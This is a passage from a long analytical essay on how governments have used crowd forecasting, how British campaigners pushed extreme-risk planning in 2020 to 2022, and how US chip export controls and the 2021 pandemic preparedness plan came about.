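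Statisticians can improve on a plain average of forecasts by giving more weight to people with good records and by "extremising", or pushing the result towards 0 or 100 per cent. The reasoning is that each person has only part of the evidence and hedges accordingly, so the group knows more than its average suggests. *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*, the US government's case study of the IARPA tournament, gives the example of moving a 70 per cent average to 90 per cent when previously accurate forecasters support it. This improves the score from 0.09 to 0.01 if the event happens, but worsens it from 0.49 to 0.81 if it does not.

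Prediction markets collect forecasts through trading. When a contract that pays $1 if North Korea conducts a nuclear test sells for 60 cents, the traders collectively put the chance of a test at about 60 per cent. Governments have had trouble using these markets. In 2003, the Pentagon's research agency cancelled a planned market in geopolitical events before trading began, after an outcry about people betting on national security.

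### IARPA's tournament

Five competing teams from universities and industry recruited thousands of volunteers, who answered about 100 questions a year on subjects such as the price of Brent crude, clashes between China and Japan, and changes of leadership in Russia and Zimbabwe. Every day each team sent its combined forecasts to an independent evaluator, who compared them with the simple average of a control group's forecasts. IARPA wanted the teams to beat that benchmark by more than 50 per cent.

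The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won easily. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* quotes a statement that the project beat the control group by 60 per cent in the first year and 78 per cent in the second. The team had randomly assigned its volunteers to different conditions, so it could also estimate what had helped. Tetlock and his colleagues credit about 10 per cent each to recruiting and keeping better forecasters, a one-hour online class in avoiding common biases, and working in teams or markets. Better statistical methods for combining the forecasts added 35 per cent.

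Each year the project also put the most accurate 2 per cent of its forecasters into elite teams and called them superforecasters. Their accuracy did not fall back towards the average, although some experts had expected it to, as happens after a run of luck. In the second year, their averaged forecasts beat the target IARPA had set for the fourth. IARPA (2017) later released millions of the tournament's forecasts, so outside researchers can check much of this.

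In a *Washington Post* column in November 2013, David Ignatius wrote that the project's best amateurs beat professional analysts with access to secrets by about 30 per cent, a claim that has often been repeated. The evidence usually cited is a study by Seth Goldstein of IARPA and colleagues, which compared the project with a prediction market on the intelligence agencies' classified network. On 139 questions in 2013 and 2014, the project's best method was 34.7 per cent more accurate than the market.

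In *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), Arb Research argued that the study does not support the claim. The winning method was an algorithm that weighted and extremised forecasts from ordinary forecasters as well as superforecasters. The researchers picked it after seeing the results, though several other methods came within 2 per cent of it. The analysts' forecasts came from a market with apparently little trading. When Arb compared like with like, the project's own market did about as well as the analysts' market, and a simple average of the project's forecasters did notably worse. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for the company that grew out of the project, have since conceded that they have no data comparing individual superforecasters with individual analysts. They rely instead on indirect evidence that, a year later, a market made up of superforecasters was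 about as accurate as the algorithm.

So the study mainly shows that a good algorithm beats a thinly traded market. It would still be remarkable if analysts who could read intercepts did no better than members of the public in a similar market. But intelligence analysts specialise, and one reader replied to Arb that an expert on the Horn of Africa may have been guessing at the price of the rouble. Another reader wrote that faith in generalist forecasters had become "too much of a community shibboleth" among effective altruists.

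It is also uncertain whether the classified market was more accurate than the agencies' written reports. To compare them, researchers asked five analysts to infer probabilities from the reports. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, disputed the conclusion that the market was more accurate. The accuracy of the probabilities the analysts inferred correlated almost perfectly (0.98) with the accuracy of their own forecasts, so the experiment may have measured the analysts' forecasting skill more than the accuracy of the reports.

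### From Foretell to RAND

CSET tried to make crowd forecasting more useful to policymakers with a pilot platform called Foretell. Policymakers tend to ask questions about the distant future that are too broad to score. *Future Indices* (Page, Aiken and Murdick, 2020) proposed connecting these questions to near-term trends that people can measure and forecast. In one exercise, CSET took the question of how the Pentagon's relationship with Silicon Valley would develop and broke it into measurable parts. The platform was open to the public and fairly small. By November 2020, more than 500 forecasters had received scores on 20 questions (Pineda, *The Making of a Top Forecaster*, 2020).

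Russell (2022) announced in *Foretell Now Part of INFER Program Supporting U.S. Government Policymaking* that Foretell had become part of a larger programme called INFER in January 2022. A government-funded laboratory at the University of Maryland, where Adam Russell was chief scientist, ran INFER with the software company Cultivate Labs. INFER's first questions covered AI, quantum computing, biotechnology and the effects of climate change. The programme was meant for the intelligence agencies and the Defense and State departments. *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen 2022) expected two further platforms for federal staff before the end of the year. But when RAND took over the programme two years later, it described INFER as a public site with "the goal of expanding to government classified sites in the future" (RAND 2024).

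Matheny was RAND's president by then. The renamed RAND Forecasting Initiative aimed to become the world's leading crowd forecasting enterprise on policy questions, a goal that RAND (2025) restated in May 2025. The programme has since closed. RAND keeps a read-only archive that lists 3,433 forecasters, 200,901 forecasts and 409 questions, 298 of them scored. The archive includes no reason for the closure. RAND still works on forecasting, and *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) presents it as an addition to analysts' existing methods.

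### Cosmic Bazaar and Metaculus

The British government started a forecasting platform, Cosmic Bazaar, in April 2020 to improve its intelligence analysis. Civil servants, diplomats, police officers and spies use it to predict, for instance, whether China will invade Taiwan by a given date, how far Arctic sea ice will retreat or how fast Covid-19 infections will fall. The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* reported 1,300 forecasters and more than 10,000 forecasts after a year. By February 2023 the platform had 2,000 forecasters from 41 departments and several allied countries, according to INFER (2023). INFER had just agreed to ask its own users some of the same questions. Cosmic Bazaar's forecasters are anonymous and compete only for rankings.

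Ciocca and her colleagues suggested Cosmic Bazaar as a model for the United States, mainly because so many officials took part. Their participation is evidence that the platform was popular with forecasters, but not that ministers used its forecasts. In August 2024 the Cabinet Office (2024) was looking for a company to supply an off-the-shelf crowd forecasting platform, so it evidently wanted to continue with the method, though perhaps with different software.

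Metaculus is a public website not run by governments. It gives more weight to forecasters with strong records, as Collins explains in *Forecasting Platforms*. *Collaborative Intelligence*, a memo from the Federation of American Scientists, includes a prototype Metaculus dashboard as an illustration. The memo urged the administration taking office in 2025 to revive crowd forecasting in the intelligence agencies and suggested that RAND's platform could host the work.

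### Who paid

Governments, not effective altruist donors, paid for the research that made crowd forecasting respectable. IARPA funded the Good Judgment Project, American intelligence agencies funded their own market, and the British government created Cosmic Bazaar. Open Philanthropy's money came later and went mostly to public platforms and advice. Open Philanthropy was by far the largest funder of CSET when CSET ran Foretell, and it gave INFER its seed funding. It also supported the paper by Ciocca and her colleagues, which advised the agencies on how to adopt forecasting, and Arb's review, which undermined one of the most popular arguments for adopting it.

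### Whether officials used the forecasts

Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, studied what became of the US government's forecasting projects. About 4,300 people had made 190,000 forecasts on the classified prediction market since 2010, but one official estimated that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports had ever cited the market. None of the 25 national security professionals they interviewed knew of any attempt to include results from the IARPA tournament's methods in a finished report, although the agencies did circulate the Good Judgment Project's training material.

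The National Intelligence Council took over the prediction market and then handed it back to IARPA, whose leaders decided that running a mature system was not a research agency's job. The market's funding expired in 2020.

Samotin and her colleagues asked interviewees how a new forecasting programme could survive beyond the research stage. They sorted the answers by the obstacle each implied, though many implied more than one.

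| Obstacle | Share of interviewees |
|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | 60% |
| Decision-makers' lack of interest in probabilities | 56% |
| Ignorance or doubt of the forecasts' accuracy | 48% |
| Difficulty of use | 8% |
| Lack of transparency | 8% |

Analysts had no professional reason to cite crowd forecasts and some reason to avoid them, because scored forecasts record who was wrong and give a junior analyst's opinion as much weight as a senior one's. One former analyst had assumed that the market's users were "people who were bored" and had no actual job. Many interviewees thought a single powerful champion could fix this, because analysts would start supplying the crowd's number if a senior official asked to see it in every briefing.

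The researchers found most interviewees through their own contacts or earlier forecasting projects, so the interviewees may have been more inclined than other officials to blame the bureaucracy. Even so, some criticised the forecasts themselves. One said that most important foreign policy choices do not depend on whether the chance of something is 20 or 40 per cent. Another thought the tools made analysis "more accurate rather than more useful". Similarly, according to the Federation of American Scientists' memo, IARPA's tournaments favoured questions that were easy to write and settle over questions that were relevant to policy.

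Officials seem to want numbers instead of vague words. Most of those Ciocca and her colleagues interviewed, apparently the same 25 people, preferred percentages. When asked what "moderately likely" meant, most gave figures between 50 and 75 per cent. The agencies' official scale doesn't help much, because "likely" can mean anything from 55 to 80 per cent. Using a number instead would make a briefing clearer, but the minister or general may still make the same decision.

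Documented cases of a crowd forecast changing a government's decision are hard to find. Russell said in 2023 that INFER and Cosmic Bazaar had a positive impact on policy, but gave no example. At the end of 2024, RAND (2024) still described its progress as groundwork for bringing crowd forecasts into high-stakes decisions. One of Samotin's interviewees thought that a few stories of forecasts affecting senior policymakers' choices would help the method more than any study of accuracy. Matheny has argued that when a war costs trillions of dollars, making forecasts of individual strategies even one percentage point more accurate would be worth tens of billions. That is plausible, but a forecast saves money only if it leads someone to change a plan.

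### Forecasting extinction and advanced AI

Longtermists are most interested in forecasting questions that cannot be resolved for decades, if ever. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and biological risks. It rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median specialist gave a 6 per cent chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster 1 per cent. For any catastrophe, including one that humanity survives, the figures were 20 and 9 per cent.

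Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* points out that Toby Ord's estimate of about 16 per cent is 16 times the superforecasters' figure of about 1 per cent. The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because Ord's figure covers every existential risk, not only extinction. The gap still matters for policy, because a 1 per cent risk of extinction spread evenly until 2100 comes to about 0.13 percentage points a decade, barely more than the 0.1-point reduction that Shulman and Thornley assume for their package.

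Brier scores cannot show which group is right about extinction. If humanity survives to 2100, a forecast of 1 per cent scores 0.0001 and one of 6 per cent scores 0.0036, a trivial difference on a single question. If humanity does not survive, nobody can score the forecasts. The best available check is the same people's accuracy on shorter-term questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examined 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate overall. This gives no strong reason to prefer either extinction forecast, and accuracy over three years may be a poor guide to accuracy over 78.

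Superforecasters and specialists both did badly on at least one question about AI. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance and specialists 8.6 per cent (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). Their Brier scores on this question, where lower is better, were about 0.95 and 0.84. A forecast of 50 per cent would have scored 0.25.

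The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports results from April and May 2026. The panel considered a demanding definition of artificial general intelligence, a commercial system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90 per cent of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert saw an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If it did arrive this century, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2047.

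Since the previous summer, both groups had raised their estimates of AI's effect on society by 2040, and the superforecasters had raised theirs more. Some of the new forecasts were already looking too low before the survey closed. Experts expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI models would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. On 8 May 2026, the research organisation METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

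## Extreme risks in British government planning, 2020 to 2022

When Covid-19 arrived, British emergency planning relied on the National Security Risk Assessment, a confidential catalogue of the most serious threats and hazards, which the Cabinet Office compiled every two years, and on a shorter public version, the National Risk Register. The 2019 assessment covered about 130 risks. During the pandemic, a small network of researchers and campaigners, partly funded by effective altruist donors, tried to change how the government handled the rarest and worst of these risks.

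### How officials scored risks

The House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021) describes how the government assessed risks. The department responsible for a risk wrote a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which lay between the most likely outcome and the worst possible one. Officials scored the scenario from one to five for its likelihood over the next two years and from one to five for its impact. Each extra point on either scale meant a tenfold increase. They then placed the risk on a grid of likelihood against impact.

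The government had treated a pandemic as a top-tier security risk for a decade, but it was expecting influenza and projected no more than 100 deaths from a coronavirus. The actual toll was about 211,000, according to the opening speech in a House of Lords (2023) debate on the subject. Officials had picked the wrong scenario, and they had prepared too little even for the risks they recognised.

The method worked less well for events rarer than pandemics. Roger Hargreaves, who ran the Cabinet Office's civil emergencies secretariat, defended the two-year horizon by arguing that longer forecasts are less certain. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, disagreed: "If you take a two-year outlook, you get the wrong answer." Even very dangerous possibilities look negligible over two years. Toby Ord estimated a 1 in 30 chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics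 this century. If that risk is spread evenly, it comes to about 0.07 per cent over two years and 0.5 per cent over 15.

John Beddington, a former chief scientific adviser, objected to the impact score, which was an average of measures such as harm to people, economic damage and disruption to essential services. If there were seven measures, an event that scored five for harm to people and two for everything else would average 2.4. It would rank below an event that scored three on every measure but did only a hundredth of the harm to people. The likelihood scores were also unreliable, especially for deliberate attacks, where officials had no statistics and could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

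David Spiegelhalter and Alexandra Freeman, of Cambridge's Winton Centre for Risk and Evidence Communication, pointed out that any one of these disasters is unlikely to happen during a government's term, so no government gains much by preparing. Better risk scores would not have changed that incentive. The Cabinet Office also had no power to audit departments' plans, and the ministerial committee on the subject had not met since it was suspended in July 2019.

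### The campaigners

Two Cambridge students, Tildy Stokes and Natalie Jones, set up the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations in October 2017. All-party groups are informal groups of MPs and peers with no official powers or funding. This one wanted ministers to consider the rights of future generations and deal with existential and catastrophic risks. Sam Hilton, a former civil servant who describes his background as partly in effective altruism, ran it from March 2019. In a chapter of Cargill and John's *The Long View* (2021), he says the group's first £28,000 came through the Centre for Effective Altruism and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. By June 2022 it had received over $250,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and over $60,000 from Effective Altruism Funds, according to the EA Forum's *All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations*.

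The students had help from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which studies threats to humanity's survival. Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal and a member of the House of Lords, co-founded the centre and became an officer of the group.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) is a think tank set up by two former civil servants. Its leaders in 2021 were Angus Mercer, a former adviser in the international development secretary's office, and Sophie Dannreuther, a former strategy consultant in the Cabinet Office. Tiratelli (2023), in *Effective Altruism Is Infiltrating UK Politics and It’s Time We Woke Up*, an article for the left-wing outlet Novara Media, put CLTR's income at over £2 million a year, much of it from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and the American writer Sam Harris. CLTR turned academic work into specific, costed proposals, timed them for a spending review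 and offered officials meetings and workshops with the researchers.

### *Future Proof*

CLTR published its main set of proposals on 2 June 2021. Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther (2021), in *Future Proof*, were the lead authors. The full list of 11 on the Cambridge centre's page for Ord, Mercer and colleagues (2021), in *Future Proof*, also includes Hilton and Jade Leung, later the prime minister's AI adviser. They define extreme risks as high-impact threats with global reach, including both global catastrophic and existential risks. They concentrate on engineered diseases and AI because they thought climate change and nuclear weapons already got much more attention from policymakers. There are 19 recommendations in four areas:

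- On biosecurity, they wanted one body to be responsible for all biological threats, a Biosecurity Leadership Council to connect scientists with security officials, and compulsory screening of synthetic DNA for dangerous pathogens. They also proposed a £3 million prize for tests that identify unknown pathogens from the genetic material in a patient's sample.
- On AI, they wanted the government to track progress, hire technical experts, stress-test AI systems throughout their working lives and update its definition of lethal autonomous weapons. They also wanted it to keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons.
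- On risk management, they asked for a better national risk assessment, a Chief Risk Officer, a "red team" whose job is to attack the government's plans, and a new discount rate for weighing future benefits. Smaller items covered defence software and the electricity grid.
- On research, they wanted more money for AI safety, biosecurity and long-term forecasting, and free computing power for AI safety and other socially useful work.

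The measures with an annual price add up to about £53 million a year, of which £35 million is for computing power. Ord and his colleagues compare this with a cost of over £300 billion for Covid-19 in 2020 alone. They do not estimate how far the measures would reduce the chance of another such disaster, which weakens the comparison, but at that price a small reduction would be enough to justify them.

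### What the government adopted

*Future Proof* came too late to influence the Integrated Review of March 2021, the government's statement of foreign and security policy. The review already mentioned "low-probability, catastrophic-impact threats" and promised to re-examine the risk assessment's method and produce a national resilience strategy. RUSI's *Strengthening the UK's National Resilience* (2021) said it was perhaps surprising that Britain did not have one.

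An earlier paper by the All-Party Group is more likely to have had influence. Brian and Hilton (2021), in *APPG for Future Generations Impact report*, say that after Hilton wrote a paper on British risk management, Cabinet Office staff emailed in November 2020 to commit privately to reviewing the method. The Deputy National Security Adviser later thanked Hilton by letter for contributing to the Integrated Review. This is unusually good evidence of access and suggests some influence on the wording. But Brian and Hilton recognised that officials may have been planning the review anyway, because their success had come so easily.

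The House of Lords committee reported in December 2021. Its recommendations overlap heavily with those in *Future Proof*, as the table shows. The last column is based mainly on *APPG for Future Generations past impact review and personal retrospective*, which Hilton posted under his forum name, weeatquince (2025).

| *Future Proof*, June 2021 | Lords committee, December 2021 | What followed |
|---|---|---|
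| Make the risk assessment capture extreme risks | Look five years ahead, and 15 for the rarest risks; use several scenarios | Partly adopted: five years for some risks, and less reliance on a single worst case |
| Appoint a Chief Risk Officer | Appoint one to head an independent Office for Preparedness and Resilience | Altered: a Head of Resilience in the Cabinet Office, without statutory powers |
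| Create a permanent red team | Seek outside challenge and use red teams in exercises | Promised in 2023 and again in July 2025 |
| Revise the discount rate | Count the future benefits of prevention and set a spending target | Dropped: no public change |
| Reorganise biosecurity | Renew the 2018 Biological Security Strategy and publish a plan for carrying it out | Adopted in part: a new strategy in 2023 |

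The UK Government's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022) agreed with the "spirit" of the Lords report, wording that left room to reject the expensive parts. The month before, Ord, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Mercer (2022) had argued in *Extreme Risks and The UK National Resilience Strategy* that extreme risks should be central to the promised strategy. The government published the strategy later in 2022 as the Resilience Framework. Hilton judges the overall changes to be incremental rather than transformative. He says the public register still leaves out some very unlikely disasters, such as those caused by supervolcanoes or AI, though other government documents discuss AI and the government funds AI safety research. Most of the action on AI came in 2023, with the summit and the safety institute.

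Officials accepted better analysis more readily than new powers or spending rules. Ministers risk little by adopting a longer horizon, whereas an independent auditor can embarrass them. The Treasury had a particular reason to resist a lower discount rate, since it would make many long-lived projects look better, not only those that prevent disasters. At 3.5 per cent a year, £1 billion of damage avoided in 30 years counts as about £356 million today. Changing the rate might also have done less for preparedness than the campaigners hoped, because a pandemic could come next year and many of the benefits of preparing for one are therefore not distant.

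The biosecurity result is weak evidence of CLTR's influence. The Lords committee complained that the government had never fully carried out its 2018 strategy, and Covid-19 gave ministers a strong reason to return to it. *Future Proof* refers to an upcoming biosecurity review, so work on a replacement was under way before CLTR made its proposals.

### Who else was asking

The Lords committee heard from 85 witnesses and received 99 written submissions. Many of the critics had no apparent connection with effective altruism. Tim Stone, chairman of the Nuclear Industry Association, wanted a group outside the electoral cycle to manage extreme risks. Spiegelhalter asked for a high-profile figure to scrutinise preparations, and the former minister Oliver Letwin supported an independent statutory body. Airmic, an association of corporate risk managers, wanted more frequent updates to the risk register.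 *A State of Preparedness* (2021), WiredGov's summary of another study from the same month as *Future Proof*, also reported deficiencies in how the government anticipated and prepared for emergencies.

The committee had links to the campaigners. Hilton says the All-Party Group successfully requested its creation, although peers needed little persuading to examine emergency planning in 2020. Two of the committee's 12 members, Rees and the former defence secretary Des Browne, had ties to the Cambridge centre, and both endorsed *Future Proof*. Cassidy Nelson and Piers Millett, who contributed to the report's biosecurity chapter, gave evidence to the committee, as did Letwin, who also endorsed the report. The agreement between the two reports is therefore less impressive than if they had been independent.

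The two reports also define "extreme risk" differently. The House of Lords definition covers events that do widespread damage to a society and frustrate the government's aims, even if they affect only one country or region. The committee studied a damaged reservoir in Derbyshire as well as pandemics. This broad definition made the subject easier for ordinary emergency planners to accept, but a country can become much better at handling floods and blackouts while doing little to reduce the risk of human extinction.

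In 2021 Hilton and Brian estimated that the All-Party Group had done 85 per cent of the useful outside work to bring about the review of the risk assessment. They put the chance that the review would not have happened without the group at 67 per cent. In his 2025 review, which assesses the Lords committee and the risk assessment review together, Hilton put the group's share at 50 per cent, because organisations such as CLTR had done much of the later work, and kept the other estimate at 67 per cent. He also lowered his rating of the impact from high to medium. These are guesses by an interested party, though he deserves some credit for revising his own assessment downward.

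### The Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill

The group's most ambitious project was the Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill, which its co-chair, Lord Bird, introduced in the Lords. Bird was a founder of *The Big Issue*, a magazine that homeless people sell. The bill would have made the government assess how changes in tax, spending and policy would affect future generations, and it would have created a commissioner to look after their interests and a parliamentary committee on the subject. Bird modelled it on a Welsh law and wanted it mainly to keep people from falling into poverty, so his support did not depend on concern about extinction.

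Labour and the Greens promised a future generations bill in their 2019 manifestos, but the Conservatives won. In March 2020 the government said it could not support the bill as it stood. Brian and Hilton describe redesigning it to appeal to Conservative MPs. Bird brought it back in May 2021, and the Conservative MP Simon Fell introduced a version in the Commons the next month. Only three peers spoke against Bird's bill when the Lords debated it. It had reached committee stage by October, but it never became law. The Attorney General's office had told the campaigners that existing arrangements were sufficient.

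A similar idea went slightly further in Scotland. Philippa Whitford, a Scottish National Party MP and a vice-chair of the group, got a resolution through her party's conference in November 2020, and the Scottish Government later planned to appoint a commissioner. By December 2025, Hilton thought legislation to create one was somewhat unlikely.

The campaign seems to have won much sympathy because the principle was hard to oppose, while ministers had little reason to accept new legal duties. Hilton has since concluded that work on specific risks might have achieved more. The group lapsed in March 2024, when its only staff member had a family emergency, and did not resume events until November 2025.

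### The "revolving door"

A Cabinet Office source told Tiratelli in 2023 that the research centres had built a "revolving door" between themselves and the civil service. Tiratelli, a sociologist who has given away a tenth of his income since 2014, cited CLTR and Impactful Government Careers, a mentoring service whose head was a civil servant on a career break that the Centre for Effective Altruism had funded. He also worried that effective altruists were drawn to neoliberal policies, especially on housing.

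Much of what these groups did was ordinary policy work. Charities, companies and professional bodies send evidence to Parliament, and the Lords committee published what it received. When the Cabinet Office asked the public for ideas on its resilience strategy, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk put its submission online for anyone to criticise. Former officials often join think tanks because they know how departments work. Neither of Tiratelli's examples shows an official doing a favour in return for a job.

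But openness about formal evidence does not cover private contacts. The All-Party Group exchanged emails with the Cabinet Office and wrote speaking notes for Wera Hobhouse, a Liberal Democrat MP who also endorsed *Future Proof*. The same few people also appeared in several organisations. In an article on research spending, Belfield and Stokes identify Stokes as both a co-founder of the group and a consultant to CLTR. An official who heard the same advice from the group, CLTR and the Cambridge centre might have mistaken it for three independent opinions.

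Tiratelli's complaint about money is stronger where donors are unknown. Labour for the Long Term gave £30,000 for a policy adviser to Wes Streeting, then shadow health secretary. It denied any alignment with longtermism or effective altruism. The All-Party Group named its funders, but Labour for the Long Term would say only that its donors were Labour supporters giving in a personal capacity, so outsiders could not check who was paying for the advice.

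## Washington in 2021 and 2022: new policies, election money and the collapse of FTX

The campaigners in London mostly won better analysis. Their counterparts in Washington had more resources, because several former CSET researchers now held White House jobs and a young cryptocurrency billionaire was willing to fund lobbying and election campaigns. Their results varied widely by policy.

### The chip controls of October 2022

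On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department announced rules meant to stop China from buying the most advanced computer chips or making its own. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) lists nine measures. The most important restrictions are these:

- Exporters need a licence to send China the most powerful chips, computers that contain them, or parts for a Chinese supercomputer.
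- Suppliers need a licence to equip a Chinese factory that makes advanced chips. For logic chips, which do calculations, this means modern designs at 16 or 14 nanometres or below (smaller numbers mean newer technology). The bureau presumes that it will refuse if the factory is Chinese-owned, and decides case by case if a multinational owns it.
- Some goods made abroad need an American licence too, if American tools or know-how went into them.
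- American citizens and green card holders need a licence to help make chips at these factories. According to Ambrose (2022), in *New Semiconductor Export Controls Coming Into Focus*, this drew much of the early attention, and firms had to suspend some of their work in China at once.

Khan and Flynn had proposed part of this two and a half years earlier in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* (2020). They pointed out that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands controlled over 90 per cent of the market for chipmaking equipment, while China produced about 2 per cent. They estimated that if the three countries withheld the tools needed for transistors of 45 nanometres or less, China's share of the world's chip capacity would fall from 15.2 to 10.6 per cent, or from 3 to 0.2 per cent when weighted by chip quality. China would then have to import its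 best chips, and the countries selling them could refuse to supply its army and surveillance agencies while still selling to everyone else.

Saif Khan worked this out at greater length in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (2021), a paper for CSET. The table compares both papers with what the government did.

| | Proposals of 2020 and 2021 | Rules of October 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking tools | Presume refusal for key tools, starting with lithography for 45 nanometres and below | Presume refusal for Chinese-owned factories working at 16 or 14 nanometres and below |
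| Advanced chips | Keep selling for peaceful commercial use; refuse military and surveillance users | Require a licence for every buyer in China, and presume refusal |
| Chips made abroad with American technology | Control them, as one option | Controlled |
| Allies | Act together, and avoid acting alone where others can supply | The United States acted first; Japan and the Netherlands agreed in January 2023 |

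The government adopted the idea about tools in a narrower form and went well beyond the idea about chips. Khan and Flynn wanted the United States to keep selling chips to China, partly so that Chinese factories would not replace the imports. A general ban gives up that advantage. Export Compliance Daily (2020) quoted Flynn in July as saying that the United States "should use precision with export controls" and be very careful about anything that might disrupt trade with China.

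The best account of how the rules came about is The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), based on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials. By 2021 Khan, Jason Matheny, Ben Buchanan and Tarun Chhabra had moved from CSET into the administration. Chris McGuire joined them from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which had recommended export controls to Congress. They were told to start work on chipmaking equipment as early as the presidential transition. Several former officials describe Chhabra as a key architect of the policy because he got the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments to cooperate. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies called CSET and the commission the two most influential institutions outside government on the subject. The two overlapped, since Matheny had also sat on the commission.

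But the people with the power to decide had not come from CSET. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, backed the plan and explained it in public. President Biden approved it by early 2022 and told his staff to "use a scalpel". The White House went ahead before the allies had agreed. Alan Estevez, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, said this showed the allies that the United States was willing to bear some of the cost itself. Officials also wanted to act before Chinese firms could buy Nvidia's new H100 chip, and China's military exercises around Taiwan that August made the case seem more urgent.

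The first Trump administration had already done much of the groundwork. It blocked Huawei from American technology in 2019, extended American jurisdiction to foreign-made goods in 2020, blacklisted China's leading chipmaker and pressed the Netherlands to restrict exports of its best lithography machines. Other think tanks had also noticed that chipmaking equipment was a bottleneck. CSIS's *Managing Semiconductor Exports to China* called it a chokepoint, though it warned against accidentally harming American and allied companies. Some tightening of export controls would therefore probably have happened without CSET. The former CSET staff probably made the rules earlier, broader and technically better, which is a very large effect by the standards of think tanks.

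Open Philanthropy, which funded Khan's papers, may not have wanted this effect. In 2019 it had worried that American officials cared too much about technological superiority. In September 2022 Sullivan said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as chips. The arguments in Khan's papers concern weapons, surveillance, supply chains and, briefly, arms races, and a reader could accept all of them without any interest in longtermism.

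The rules had an effect but needed repeated revision. Nvidia designed weaker chips for China, the A800 and H800, and the Commerce Department banned their sale there too in October 2023. During that revision the department, under Gina Raimondo, had proposed letting Nvidia sell a chip roughly as good as the A800, but the White House and the other departments overruled it. Raimondo later called trying to hold China back "a fool's errand". China's share of Nvidia's revenue fell from 21 per cent in 2022 to 13 per cent in 2024, although sales there almost tripled in dollars. In August 2025 the second Trump administration allowed Nvidia to sell its H20 chip to China in return for 15 per cent of the proceeds.

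### The pandemic plan

The White House's *American Pandemic Preparedness* (2021) set out a programme costing $65.3 billion over seven to ten years. Its central aim was to design, test and review a vaccine against any human virus within 100 days of recognising a threat, compared with the 314 days taken for the first Covid-19 vaccines. There would be enough doses for every American within 130 days and for the world within 200.

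Vaccines would get $24.2 billion and treatments $11.8 billion, together more than half the total. The rest included $6.5 billion for American public health services, $5 billion for diagnostic tests and $3.1 billion for early warning, partly by sequencing the viruses in sewage. Another $3.1 billion would go to better protective equipment and cleaner indoor air. The plan compared the whole effort to the Apollo programme. A single office, "Mission Control", would manage everything and have the power to move money between agencies.

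Only $2 billion, about 3 per cent, was for preventing laboratory accidents and biological weapons, the dangers that most concern longtermists. Their interest in the spending went beyond that share, because a vaccine factory that can respond to any virus is useful whether the virus came from an animal or a laboratory.

The plan's economic case assumed a pandemic as costly as Covid-19, at $16 trillion, every 20 years, for an average loss of $800 billion a year. That rate looks too pessimistic. Only three outbreaks in the plan's list since 1918 killed more than 1.1 million people: influenza in 1918, HIV and Covid-19. That is roughly one every 35 years. Even at Shulman and Thornley's rate of one such pandemic a century, the average loss would be $160 billion a year, and a programme costing $6.5 billion to $9.3 billion a year would pay for itself by reducing that loss by 4 to 6 per cent.

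Eric Lander, the president's science adviser, and Beth Cameron, who directed global health security at the National Security Council, presented the plan to reporters on 3 September (White House, *On-the-Record Press Call by Office of Science and Technology Policy Director*, 2021). Effective altruist money was more visible in the lobbying for the plan.

Guarding Against Pandemics was a nonprofit run by Gabe Bankman-Fried, a former trader and congressional aide, and funded by his brother Sam, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Lee Harris, who interviewed both brothers for *The American Prospect* in September 2021, found that they had chosen to work quietly. Sam thought people had not yet built political identities around pandemic preparedness. He feared that publicity would drag it into the partisan fight over Covid-19, while a dull budget line might pass unnoticed.

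Many others also supported the spending. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *25 Stakeholder Groups ask Congress to Support the $16 Billion Funding Level* (2021) announced a joint letter to congressional leaders. According to the Big Cities Health Coalition's *BCHC and Partners Urge Congress to Support $16 billion in Pandemic Preparedness*, the signatories included Guarding Against Pandemics, the American Society for Microbiology, an association of public health laboratories, and biotechnology companies that stood to gain from the spending. Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, organised a letter from 20 members of Congress supporting the full $30 billion that Biden had first requested.

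The money shrank anyway.

| Date | Step | New money for preparedness |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2021 | Biden's first proposal | $30 billion |
| September 2021 | White House request for a first instalment of the plan | $15 billion |
| September 2021 | Bill passed by a House committee | $16 billion |
| Autumn 2021 | Reduced version of the Build Back Better bill | About $10 billion |
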